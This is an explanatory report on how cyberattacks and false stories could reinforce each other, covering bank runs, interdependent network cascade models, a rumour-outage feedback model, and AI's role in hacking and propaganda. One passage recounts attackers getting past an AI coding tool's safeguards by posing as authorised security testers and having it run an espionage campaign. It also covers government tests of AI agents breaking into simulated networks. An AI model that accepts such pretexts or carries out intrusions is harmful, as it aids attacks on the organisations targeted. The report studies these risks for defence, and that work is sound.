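| 1 | 1,780 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 1,560 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 1,300 | 1,650 |
| 4 | 1,120 | 500 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 900 | None (gone after 19 minutes) | None (gone after 36 minutes) |

The cash lasts just over nine hours in the steady run and less than half as long in the growing run, even though the growing run starts more slowly.

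The two-hour outage gives the bank only 17 more minutes. When the app returns, customers try to withdraw the $1.1 billion they couldn't get earlier, along with the $1.6 billion they would have wanted in the fifth hour anyway. The outage helps the bank only if it uses the time. If it borrowed $3 billion against its loans before the app came back, it could get through the fifth hour with $1.9 billion left, though it would still fail soon afterwards unless the run slowed.

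If the bank can't borrow, it has to start selling loans, and the false story gradually becomes true. By the time customers have withdrawn $6 billion, the bank has sold $5 billion of loans for $4 billion. It was only short of cash that morning, but the $1 billion loss has wiped out everything it had beyond its debts and left it insolvent.

The example assumes that the outage does not frighten any more customers. If customers took it as proof of the rumour and joined the run, the bank might have to close sooner, and the closure would convince still more people, creating a true feedback loop. This may have happened to a small extent in the Bulgarian run, since news that a bank has closed can alarm customers, but nobody has separated the effect of the closure from that of the emails.

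### From one bank to the payment system

Large banks are much better prepared than the invented one. Duffie and Younger looked at 12 of the largest US banks, using figures from late 2018. These banks held $2.8 trillion in deposits from companies and other institutions, and had enough cash and easily sold securities to cover 78% of that amount. Only about 25% was in reserves at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), which banks can use immediately.

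Duffie and Younger then asked how a typical large bank would cope over 30 days. They estimated that US rules at the time required banks to prepare for an outflow of about 24%, and they tested losses of 50% and 75%, with most of the money leaving early. The bank survived the 50% run. In the 75% run it fell moderately short for a time, but it could probably have filled the gap by borrowing against its securities or from the Federal Reserve. The researchers describe the scenarios as purely illustrative, because nobody knows how fast such a run would be. Banks that specialise in holding securities for others were less protected and could cover only about half of these deposits.

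Their greater worry is that payments could seize up even if every bank survives. Eisenbach and colleagues studied this using records of real payments between US banks in 2018. They imagined that one of the five most active banks could receive payments for a day but not send any, making it a "liquidity black hole". On average, 6% of the other institutions would fall below a safe level of reserves by the end of the day. These include some very large banks, so they hold about 38% of the assets of all the banks apart from the one attacked. If the attack lasted five days, the total shortfall would grow from $122 billion to about $1 trillion.

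A rumour could add to this by making healthy banks hold on to their money. When a bank is unsure which of its partners have been hacked, it may delay payments until others have paid. In the simulation, this hoarding only slightly increased the number of banks in trouble, but the delayed payments were worth almost as much as the US economy produces in a day. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that rumours about an unnamed bank could also lead people to withdraw money from banks that nobody has attacked. They did not simulate a false rumour, though, and bankers can check one by phoning each other and the Federal Reserve.

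*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) documents part of this pattern in a real attack. Hackers forced a company that handles payments for many banks offline for several days. Backup plans at the banks and the company cut the immediate disruption by more than half. Banks that didn't use the company still ran short of money because they weren't receiving payments, so they had to borrow or draw on their reserves. Being able to send payments after hours helped stop the trouble from spreading further. This is good evidence that the effects of an outage can spread from bank to bank without any rumour.

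An attacker would also gain more by striking in a crisis, when depositors are likely to be more receptive to bad news. In *When It Rains, It Pours*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimated that an attack on one of the five largest banks would have done about 50% more damage in late February and early March 2020, when the pandemic was upsetting financial markets, than during the rest of that year. They also note that no cyberattack has yet threatened the US financial system as a whole.

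### Social media and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

The bad news behind the run on Silicon Valley Bank, often called the first Twitter-fuelled bank run, was largely true. The bank had lost heavily on bonds, and Axios reports that almost none of its deposits, by value, were insured. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, its managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, and California's banking regulator closed it that day. The case shows how fast modern depositors can withdraw their money, but it is less useful for showing the effect of a false story.

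*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examines how other US banks fared during the run. Banks already discussed heavily on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value. Those that also had the usual weaknesses, such as many uninsured deposits, lost more deposits that quarter. Because the researchers measured the discussion before the run, the run can't have caused it. But heavily discussed banks may differ from others in ways that are hard to rule out, such as having customers who all work in the same industry.

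More surprisingly, attention on Twitter made the run worse, especially when people shared the tweets widely, but negative tweets did not. This fits Diamond's argument quite well, since depositors who see a widely shared tweet can infer that other depositors are watching the same bank. It may also mean that a bank's denial could do harm if it drew attention to a rumour few customers had seen.

Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, looked for the same effect when there was no crisis, using data on US banks from 2009 to 2022. They measured how strongly non-core deposits, the kind most likely to be withdrawn, responded when a bank's profits fell. Compared with the third of banks that Twitter users mentioned least, the response was 41% stronger at the middle third and 74% stronger at the third they mentioned most. Core deposits, which include most ordinary insured accounts,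 showed no such effect. They also found that negative tweets mattered, but less than a third as much as attention.

They also found that Twitter attention made a difference only when a bank's profits were worse than normal. Neither study separated true tweets from false ones, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a false story would do the most damage to a bank with real problems. An attacker would then be speeding up a run that might have happened anyway, and it would be very hard to tell afterwards how much the story contributed to the failure.

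### False news and share prices

Financial markets react to false news even faster than depositors do. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The main US share indices fell by about 1% within roughly three minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within a few more minutes. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

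On 22 May 2023, several Twitter accounts shared a fake photograph, apparently made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. One of the accounts posed as part of the news company Bloomberg. The S&P 500 fell by between 0.2% and 0.3% and recovered within minutes, before the local fire department said at about 10:27 a.m. that nothing had happened. Share prices often move that much for no obvious reason, so the image may not have caused the whole drop. The 2013 post had a much larger effect without AI, probably because it came from the real account of a news agency that traders and their software relied on.

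Neither hoax disrupted any service for long. The exchanges kept working, and the main losers were people who sold during those few minutes. Phones, websites and newsrooms in Washington were working normally on both days, so people could easily confirm that the buildings were intact. If an outage had cut the city off, prices might have stayed low for longer.

Share prices also recover quickly because the first investor to realise that a story is false can make money by buying. Nobody earns a quick profit by putting money back into a bank after a false alarm, so deposits may take much longer to return.

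## What do network models say about runaway cascades?

In mathematical models, two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly after damage that either would have survived alone. More realistic simulations of power grids often give the opposite result, because a communication network also helps operators contain a failure. Several research groups have added false stories to models of infrastructure, but mostly to study how a story affects a service, without including how the service's failure could strengthen the story. Two short equations can show when such a feedback loop would grow out of control, but nobody seems to have measured the values in these equations during a real crisis.

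### How two networks bring each other down

In a cascade, some parts of a system fail and cause others that depend on them to fail. Failures can pass back and forth between interdependent networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it, because the servers need electricity and the power stations need instructions. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known model of this.

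In the model, both networks have the same number of nodes, such as power stations or servers. Links join the nodes at random within each network. Every node also has one partner in the other network, and neither partner can work without the other. The cascade has four steps:

1. Some power stations fail at random, leaving a fraction p of them.
2. The partner of each failed station fails too.
3. These losses break the networks into fragments. Only the largest connected cluster keeps working, so every node outside it fails.
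4. The partners of those nodes fail, which breaks off more fragments. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing else fails.

If k is the average number of links a node has within its own network, the share of nodes still working at the end, P, satisfies

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Here exp(−kP) is the chance that a node has no link to the working cluster, so 1 − exp(−kP) is the chance that it has at least one. To keep working, a node must survive the initial damage. It and its partner must also each have such a link, which is why the bracketed term is squared. P appears on both sides because each node's survival depends on how many others survive.

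If p is below 2.4554/k, the only solution is P = 0, and both networks fail completely. A single network follows the same formula without the square, and its threshold is only 1/k. With an average of four links per node, the pair collapses if fewer than about 61% of nodes survive the initial damage, while a single network collapses only if fewer than 25% survive.

| Nodes surviving the first blow | Still working in a single network | Still working in a pair |
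|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually to zero, whereas the pair drops from about 31% of its nodes working at the threshold to none just below it.

The collapse can slow so much that it seems to be stopping, then speed up again. Suppose 60% of nodes survive the first blow. Solving the model round by round shows that 53% of nodes are still working after the first round of fragmentation, 43% after the second and 39% after the third. The share then falls by less than three percentage points a round and is still 28% after the ninth, but the losses then accelerate, and no nodes are working after the fifteenth. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a review that Buldyrev co-wrote, point out that a small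 amount of help during the slow period could stop the cascade.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, protect a pair of interdependent networks much less than a single network. A single network with hubs usually survives random failures because most of them hit minor nodes. In a pair, a hub's partner in the other network may be a minor node with one or two links, and the hub fails as soon as that partner is cut off.

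### Why real networks may hold up better

Researchers often illustrate the model with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulation on a map of Italy's grid in which each server depends on the nearest power station. One station fails, and four servers fail with it. Three more servers then lose their connection, and the failures continue until more than half the system is down.

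Havlin and colleagues attribute the real blackout to the coupling between the two networks. But in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues say that communication failures reportedly slowed the repairs, which made the blackout longer but not more widespread. They add that grid control systems mostly have batteries and don't run over the public internet.

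Valdez and colleagues warn that the model can't be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, which they say the original paper mentioned only as an illustration. One problem is that the model assumes only the largest cluster works, whereas a real grid can keep running in separate pieces, and operators sometimes split it deliberately to stop a failure from spreading.

Another questionable assumption is that every node depends on the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let some nodes work independently, like a server with its own emergency power supply. They found that the sudden drop disappears when dependence is weak enough. For example, if every server needs a power station but fewer than about 21% of the stations need a server, the servers' network declines gradually. Failures still pass between the networks, but there is no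 longer a point where slightly more damage destroys everything.

How suddenly networks collapse also depends on the distance between nodes that rely on each other. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models two square grids in which nodes link only to their neighbours but can depend on any node in the other grid, however far away. Any amount of this dependence makes the collapse sudden. Valdez and colleagues report that the collapse is gradual if dependent nodes are within about eight grid steps of each other, even when every node depends on another. Control equipment is often close to what it controls, so gradual collapse is probably more realistic for power grids.

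Damage concentrated in one place can be worse than the same amount scattered at random. In some of the models that Valdez and colleagues review, a hole in the network above a critical size spreads until the whole system fails, and that critical size doesn't depend on how large the network is. This matters for deliberate attacks because hackers can choose their targets.

Backup links also help, but only if every node gets them. Yağan, Qian and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Interconnecting Links in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied two networks in which a node can work as long as at least one of its supporting nodes in the other network does. With four links per node inside each network and exactly two supporters for every node, the pair survives if at least 43% of nodes remain after the initial failure. Assigning the same total number of supporting links at random raises that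 threshold to 82% and leaves about one node in seven with no supporter.

Connecting two networks can also reduce the risk to each. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled nodes that pass their load to their neighbours when overloaded, as parts of a power grid do. In one simulation, they raised the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5%. This cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network could absorb some of the load. Adding many more links raised the risk again. The largest cascades across both networks also grew, so two grid operators could each make their own grid safer while making a regional blackout more likely.

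These were two networks of the same kind sharing a load, unlike a grid and its control system. Korkali and colleagues studied a grid with its control system, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. When a line fails in a real grid, its electricity immediately moves to other lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Their simulation included this effect and a control centre that checked the grid every simulated minute and cut demand or generation to relieve overloaded lines. The centre could act only on places it could still reach through the communication network.

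They tested three versions of this model against one based on Buldyrev and colleagues' rules, removing 5% of nodes at random.

| Version | How failures pass between the networks | Effect of connecting more of the grid to communications |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep working without power. | Safer |
| Intermediate | A place that loses half its power demand has a 50% chance of losing communications. | Safer |
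| Vulnerable | A place that loses communications immediately loses power too. | Less safe |
| Buldyrev and colleagues' rules | A node fails whenever its partner does. | Less safe |

So extra connections helped when they let the control centre stop a cascade and did not easily spread failures. Korkali and colleagues think it is unrealistic to model failures as spreading easily through these connections, since engineers design grids to prevent this.

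That is reasonable for accidents, but hackers could make a real grid behave more like the vulnerable version by misusing its control system and switching off backup power, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. Korkali and colleagues tested only random failures, so their results don't show whether the benefits of a connected control system outweigh the risk of hackers taking it over.

Whether a simulated collapse is all-or-nothing can depend on how a researcher writes the simulation. Valdez and colleagues note that models that remove overloaded lines one at a time produce blackouts of many sizes, roughly as in historical records. Models that remove all overloaded parts at once tend to produce either a small blackout or a very large one.

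### Adding a false story

It isn't obvious how a rumour fits into these models, because people rarely fail the way a server does when it loses power. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) distinguishes cascading failures, in which one system's failure causes another's, from escalating failures, in which one system's failure makes a separate failure elsewhere more severe or slower to repair. It gives the North American blackout of August 2003 as an example of escalation, because a fault in the monitoring software kept operators from containing a problem with a power line. A false story that sends thousands of callers to a damaged phone network would also be closer to an escalating failure.

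*Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures* uses the term "human initiated cascades" for failures that spread between systems through changes in people's behaviour, such as a surge in mobile phone use. The single-network studies by Raman and colleagues and Waniek and colleagues modelled behaviour changes caused by false messages about electricity and traffic.

*Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* (Jamalzadeh, Barker and colleagues, 2022) goes further by combining a model of how a rumour spreads with one of how electricity reaches customers. It uses a synthetic grid for Los Angeles County, with more than 500 nodes and 600 lines, because the real layout is secret. The false story is an offer of cheap electricity, as in Raman and colleagues' London study.

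The rumour spreads like a disease. At any time, some people haven't heard it, some believe it and some have rejected it. Believers pass it on at a rate β and stop believing it at a rate γ. The ratio β/γ is the number of people each believer would convince if nobody else had heard the rumour yet. The rumour spreads if this ratio is above one and dies out if it is below one. At each step, the model routes electricity through lines of limited capacity to minimise the total shortage. It can also send corrections to a limited number of places.

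Shortages were larger when the rumour spread faster and smaller when people rejected it sooner. The number of communities that needed corrections depended more on how long the rumour lasted than on peak demand.

Some of the assumptions favor the attacker. Jamalzadeh and colleagues assume that 92% of electricity use can respond to price, and they take a price elasticity of −0.7 from earlier research, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by about 7%. But their published demand equation seems to treat 0.7 as the entire change in price-responsive use, whatever the size of the fake discount, so people who believe the discount is real would use about 64% more electricity. (With the minus sign, they would use less, which is presumably a slip.) The results are therefore more useful for identifying which conditions worsen a shortage than for estimating how large a real one would be.

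In the model, the rumour raises demand and causes a shortage, but the shortage doesn't make anyone more likely to believe the rumour. A ratio of β to γ above one means that the rumour spreads from person to person, which can happen without an outage. To study a feedback loop, the researchers would have to let β rise, or γ fall, as the shortage grew.

More recent work has mostly extended this approach to other networks and other attackers' choices:

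- Jamalzadeh, Mettenbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Weaponized disinformation spread and its impact on multi-commodity critical infrastructure networks*, consider disinformation that disrupts transport and causes shortages of goods such as food and fuel. Slides from a talk by Kash Barker to FORS (2025), the Finnish operations research society, list a further model of the New York subway.
- *Multi-objective model to protect infrastructure networks from disinformation diffusion* (2025) takes the attacker's side. It looks for the people to target first in a social network so as to reduce the flow through a power grid quickly and cheaply.
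- *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) simulates a navigation service that understates travel times on routes through the most important roads. At an attack strength of 0.3, a 30-minute journey would appear to take 21 minutes.

The traffic model is the most relevant to a feedback loop because drivers' trust in the navigation service can change from day to day. If they trust it less after a few bad journeys, the false information influences them less, so the loop would shrink the effect instead of amplifying it. The study describes its attack as an upper bound and leaves out the defences a navigation company would have.

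Barker, Bessarabova and colleagues (2025) review this field in *Risk analysis of disinformation weaponized against critical networks* and still call the danger "over-the-horizon". They too focus mainly on attackers who use false stories to change how people use a service.

### The loop gain

A much simpler model can include both directions. Suppose hackers have damaged a city's mobile network, and a false story says that the rest of it will soon fail. Let d be the percentage of calls that fail and r the percentage of residents who believe the story:

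d = d₀ + a·r

r = r₀ + b·d

Here d₀ is the disruption the hackers would cause without any rumour, and r₀ is the belief the attackers' posts would create without any outage. The number a is the strength of the rumour-to-outage link, meaning how many percentage points of failed calls each extra percentage point of believers causes. The number b is the strength of the outage-to-rumour link, meaning how many percentage points of believers each extra percentage point of failed calls creates.

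Putting the second equation into the first gives d = d₀ + a·r₀ + ab·d. Collecting the terms in d gives

d = (d₀ + a·r₀)/(1 − ab)

The product ab is the loop gain, which is how much further disruption one point of disruption causes after going once around the loop.

With the invented values d₀ = 10, r₀ = 5, a = 0.3 and b = 1.5, the hackers' damage and the first believers' calls together make 11.5% of calls fail. The loop gain is 0.45, so the next three rounds add 5.2, 2.3 and 1.0 percentage points, and later rounds add less and less. The failure rate settles at 20.9%, about twice what the hackers caused directly, and 36.4% of residents end up believing the story.

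| Change | Calls that fail | Residents who believe the story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 36.4% |
| Remove the attackers' posts (r₀ = 0) | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Halve b | 14.8% | 16.1% |
| Halve a | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| Halve the hackers' direct damage (d₀ = 5) | 11.8% | 22.7% |

Removing all the attackers' posts helps the phone network least, because the outage itself keeps leading people to believe the rumour. Weakening either link helps more, and halving the original damage helps most, so ordinary cybersecurity also limits the harm a rumour can do.

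However, this ranking depends on the chosen values. If the hackers directly caused only 2 points of disruption and the posts convinced 20% of residents, 14.5% of calls would fail. Removing the posts would cut this to 3.6%, halving a would cut it to 6.5%, and halving b would cut it to 10.3%. The ranking also depends on the goal. Halving a always reduces failed calls at least as much as halving b does, but halving b reduces belief in the story at least as much as halving a does. The options may also differ greatly in cost, which the equations do not include.

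As the loop gain approaches one, total disruption rises sharply. A gain of 0.8 multiplies the starting disruption by 5, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20. At one or above, each round is at least as large as the one before, so total disruption keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. In reality the growth would stop, at the latest when all calls fail.

The collapse in Buldyrev and colleagues' model follows the same rule. Parshani and colleagues' condition for a sudden collapse is that the two networks' responses to each other multiply to exactly one. This product, the gain, rises as fewer nodes survive the initial failure. With four links per node, a small extra loss that passes through both networks and back causes about 0.05 times as much further loss when 80% of nodes survive, about 0.3 times as much when 65% survive, and an equal loss at the threshold of 61%. A pair of networks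 can therefore withstand many small failures and still collapse after a large one.

The values of a and b probably also change during a crisis. Extra calls do no harm while a phone network has spare capacity, but they block other calls once it is full, so a could jump from nearly zero to a high value. Meanwhile, b might fall as the outage spreads and cuts more people off from the story. A loop could therefore start suddenly and still limit itself.

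### Has anyone measured the links?

No one seems to have published an estimate of both a and b from a real crisis. Jamalzadeh and colleagues took some values from earlier studies and surveys and tried a range of others, which is sensible for exploring a model but doesn't show which values are realistic.

The closest attempt is *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Hakke, Boker and colleagues, 2026), which adapts an earlier model that tracks ten features of a community in a disaster, including fear, electricity supply and the intensity of fake news. The researchers fitted the model to data from Hurricane Harvey and then tested it on Hurricane Irma. Its typical error on Harvey was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fairly large. In simulations, a coordinated response by three agencies reduced average fear by about 70% for Harvey and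 50% for Irma.

In this model, power cuts and fake news both influence how people feel, but neither influences the other. The researchers feed in a damage record that drives the electricity supply and a separate record that drives fake news, so a and b are both zero by assumption. The model also pulls every feature back towards a target between 0 and 1, so it could not show a runaway loop even if the hurricane had caused one.

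Measuring the links would be difficult because they operate at the same time. Suppose an analyst compares districts of the invented city that differ only in how many of the attackers' posts they received. The analyst would find 3.3 extra points of believers for each extra point of failed calls. If the analyst assumed that the outage caused all of the extra belief, they would estimate b at 3.3, more than twice its true value of 1.5.

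Comparing districts with and without service would give a better estimate of b if the outage was unrelated to the rumour, such as one caused by an accidental equipment fault. To estimate a, the analyst would need a story that reached some districts earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outage. Because a and b may change as a crisis gets worse, estimates from small outages might still fail to show the point at which a loop would run away.

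## What does AI add to each half of the attack?

AI has so far added more to the hacking than to the false messages. In a test published in December 2026, AI agents broke into a well-protected simulated company network at a median cost of $168, and real attackers were already using cruder tools of the same kind. Propagandists use AI to publish more, but a false story's success still seems to depend mainly on who passes it on. No public evidence shows one team using AI both to cause an outage and to spread a matching false story, although AI has made this easier to attempt.

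### AI agents that break into networks

The first detailed account of hacking done mostly by AI was Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic found that attackers had used its AI programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got around its safeguards by pretending the work was authorised security testing. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the tool did 80 to 90% of the work, from scouting the targets to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

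Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers wanted information and shut nothing down. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. The 80 to 90% figure measures how much labour the attackers saved and doesn't show how much more they achieved.

The best evidence of progress since then comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on simulated networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI reported at the time that the model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later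 version succeeded in six of ten. That version also completed an industrial control simulation that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts.

The December test used a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) explains that the agents started with a network connection but no passwords. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows computers. AISI had not planted a way in, so the agents had to find one by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

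| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, along with a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. Automated security software was running, but no security team watched the network or responded. A misconfigured router also let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network.

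On the other hand, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the small network offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks, and that AISI considers the results a minimum. A bigger budget or a human guide might improve them. The test is therefore strong evidence that AI can get through a hardened network on its own, but it doesn't show whether AI could do so unnoticed.

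At $168 a run, trying a hundred such networks would cost $16,800, so an attacker could profit even if nearly every attempt failed. Someone using the public version would first have to defeat OpenAI's safeguards. Safeguards on open-weight models don't last long, because anyone can download and modify the models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models trailed the leading models by about seven months on The Last Ones. One long run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If that lag held, Zero Energy would be within reach of open models around the middle of 2027. But AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

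### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks have been less sophisticated than the test. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used programs designed for security testing, in which an AI agent chooses and runs ordinary hacking tools. These agents cost little, and they work faster and search more thoroughly than people. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen. The agents also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect, though later versions may generate less.

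Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The two statements are compatible because the attacks reported in late November relied on old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys. So far, AI seems to have helped attackers most against organisations that neglect their systems.

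The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns against critical infrastructure and government bodies around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) The warning lists stages from reconnaissance to data theft, which suggests spying or extortion more than disruption. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI names no victims and gives no number of incidents. It is therefore hard to tell how common these attacks are.

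Withdrawing such tools has little effect once people have copies. On 8 October, the developers' platform GitHub stopped hosting ARTEX, the program that most worries both agencies. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

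### Why a break-in may not cause an outage

An intruder in a company's office network still has to reach the computers that run the service and work out how to stop them before anyone notices. For the outage to last, the intruder must also prevent a quick recovery. Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand within six hours in 2015, but Bank Sepah's outage lasted weeks because the hackers had destroyed its backups.

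A good security team can stop an intruder partway. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which CISA staff played the attackers and got into two organisations. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The test wasn't about AI, but it shows how much the outcome of an attack depends on the kind of human response that Zero Energy left out.

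How hard it is to turn a break-in into an outage also depends on the service. Ransomware gangs typically seek administrator control of a company's Windows computers, the goal in Zero Energy, before they lock everything at once. An agent that gained this control in a bank or a hospital could probably stop many services with little extra work. Power stations and waterworks are harder to stop because they use specialised controllers, and staff can often operate the equipment by hand.

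Attackers are also using AI against those controllers. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, reports that US agencies warned in August about hackers who used AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring software, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The hackers were still scouting and developing their methods, and the agencies described disruption only as a possible result.

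The NCSC said that some of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen caused downtime, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). It isn't clear how long the interruptions lasted or whether the attackers intended them, since an agent sending requests very quickly can overload a server by accident. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

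### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses before an attack. According to Martin, the head of the NCSC said in November that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But customers have to install each fix, and a hurried update can itself cause an outage. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes a warning to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

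AI might also contain a break-in as it happens. The NCSC's plans include "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain intruders, according to Futurescot. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes Cyber Shield, a related British project that would coordinate such defences nationally. These are mostly plans, and one of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough, Martin reports.

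The FBI recommends setting systems to cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This makes sense against an attacker who moves in seconds, but it could let a faked break-in shut down a healthy service before anyone has checked.

### More articles, about as persuasive

The clearest evidence of what propagandists gain from AI comes from DCWeekly, which belonged to a Russian-backed network and posed as an American news outlet. Its operators began using AI to write articles in September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the site before and after the change. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site also began covering a wider range of subjects,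 and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

A comparison over time can't show that AI caused the whole increase. The war in Gaza began less than three weeks after the switch and gave every news site more to publish. More importantly, twice as many articles may not attract twice as many readers, and the experiment measured how people reacted to an article they had been shown.

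The best measurement of how far such stories travel comes from a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about their study, which covers 11 false stories accusing Volodymyr Zelensky of extravagance. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. The campaign plants a story online, pays influencers to introduce it to a receptive audience, and relies on ordinary users to repeat it. Linvill and Warren call this "narrative laundering" because the story's origin disappears as it spreads.

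The researchers chose stories with distinctive words. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts on X containing both words and compare them with all posts about Zelensky. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of posts about him in the week after it appeared. The study also traced the stories in Google searches, which suggests that some people were curious enough to look them up.

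Eight percent is a lot of attention for an invented story, but it doesn't measure belief. The count includes people who mocked or corrected the story, and some people who searched for it were presumably checking whether it was true. Linvill argues that belief is not the main goal, because politicians may respond to what people seem to be talking about. Attention may also be enough for a story meant to start a bank run, even if many depositors doubt it.

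The study does not isolate the effect of AI. The campaign's success seems to owe more to its influencers, whom the operators first had to find. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), an earlier report on the same kind of laundering, found that digital technology let the campaign spread lies faster, more cheaply and in greater volume than Soviet propagandists could.

Experiments on persuasion suggest a slightly larger contribution from AI. In a 2024 study, Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested real Russian and Iranian propaganda on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and almost 44% of those who read versions by GPT-3, a model from 2020. A little human editing made the GPT-3 versions as persuasive as the originals.

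AI can hold a conversation with the person it is trying to persuade, which an article can't do. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models made the largest number of factual claims, and their claims were more often false. But the participants were paid and had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. Someone who gets a text about poisoned water during an outage will probably read it in seconds and ask a neighbour, so the experiments don't show how much AI would help an attacker in that situation.

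### Was false content ever scarce?

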